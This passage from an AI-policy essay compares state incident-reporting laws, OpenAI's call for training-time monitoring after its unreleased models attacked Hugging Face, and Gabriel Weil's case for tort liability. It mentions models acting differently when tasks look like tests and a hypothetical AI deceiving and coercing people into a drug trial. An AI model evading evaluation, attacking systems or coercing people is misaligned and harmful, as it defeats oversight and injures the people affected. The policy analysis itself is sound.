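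California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires similar frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can fine up to $3 million for later ones.

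Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. They mainly produce information, much of it from the developer. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to answer the bill's opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, quotes the state's own expert report on the subject: "Transparency alone is insufficient". Illinois has since adopted annual audits, but they do not begin until 2028.

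OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. It wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, with stronger security throughout. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that such rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

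The proposal is good even if it suits OpenAI. Developers can report only the incidents they discover, and required monitoring would help them discover more. But a developer that runs its own monitoring can still overlook or play down what it finds, so the rule would work much better with independent inspectors. Because a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test, the inspectors should see records of what agents did during ordinary work as well as formal evaluation results.

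Inspection also needs larger penalties to be effective. If breaking a rule carries a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $100,000. If inspectors raised the chance to 90%, the expected fine would be $900,000, which is still trivial for a company that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model for a month. Fines that grow with revenue would help, as would the power to halt a training run until the developer fixes the problem.

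### The case for relying mainly on liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, argues that AI governance should rely mainly on lawsuits, with rules of this kind filling the gaps. He starts from the fact that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A government can tax each ton of pollution because the harm per ton is fairly well known and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter. With AI, the risk from a laboratory's decision is hard to measure beforehand, but the resulting harm is often traceable to a particular system.

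Weil also argues that regulators can only require precautions that someone has already invented. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer could follow every rule and still build a dangerous one. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better precautions. This argument is much stronger for frontier models than for mammogram readers, because regulators already know what evidence to ask for with mammogram readers.

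For harms too large to pay for, Weil relies on punitive damages after near misses. In one example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a harmful drug trial, and a jury adds $2 billion in punitive damages because deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil accepts that such a chance is hard to estimate, but argues that any policy for reducing the risk needs an estimate, at least implicitly. Weil adds that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed.

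That reply is convincing against rules that try to set the right amount of safety, but less so against a duty to monitor agents or report break-ins, which is worthwhile across a very wide range of estimates. Such a duty also makes liability more effective, because victims and juries can use the information it produces. A reasonable mix for frontier models would therefore use rules to make developers look for problems and disclose them, and liability to make them pay for the problems they fail to prevent.

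Weil accepts that lawsuits have limits. They give little warning of a catastrophe if no smaller accident comes first. They may not reach a foreign developer or a project that a government has taken over, and a developer may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing its model, however much it would owe in damages. They also miss indirect harms. No court would make a company pay for publishing a model's weights, even if that helped rivals catch up and a competitor then rushed out something dangerous.

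Weil also proposes that legislators require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a model, or investors to put up enough capital, could not deploy it. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. The requirement would give outsiders a cautious second opinion before a model's release. But OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the requirement would have to apply from testing onward to cover a similar attack.
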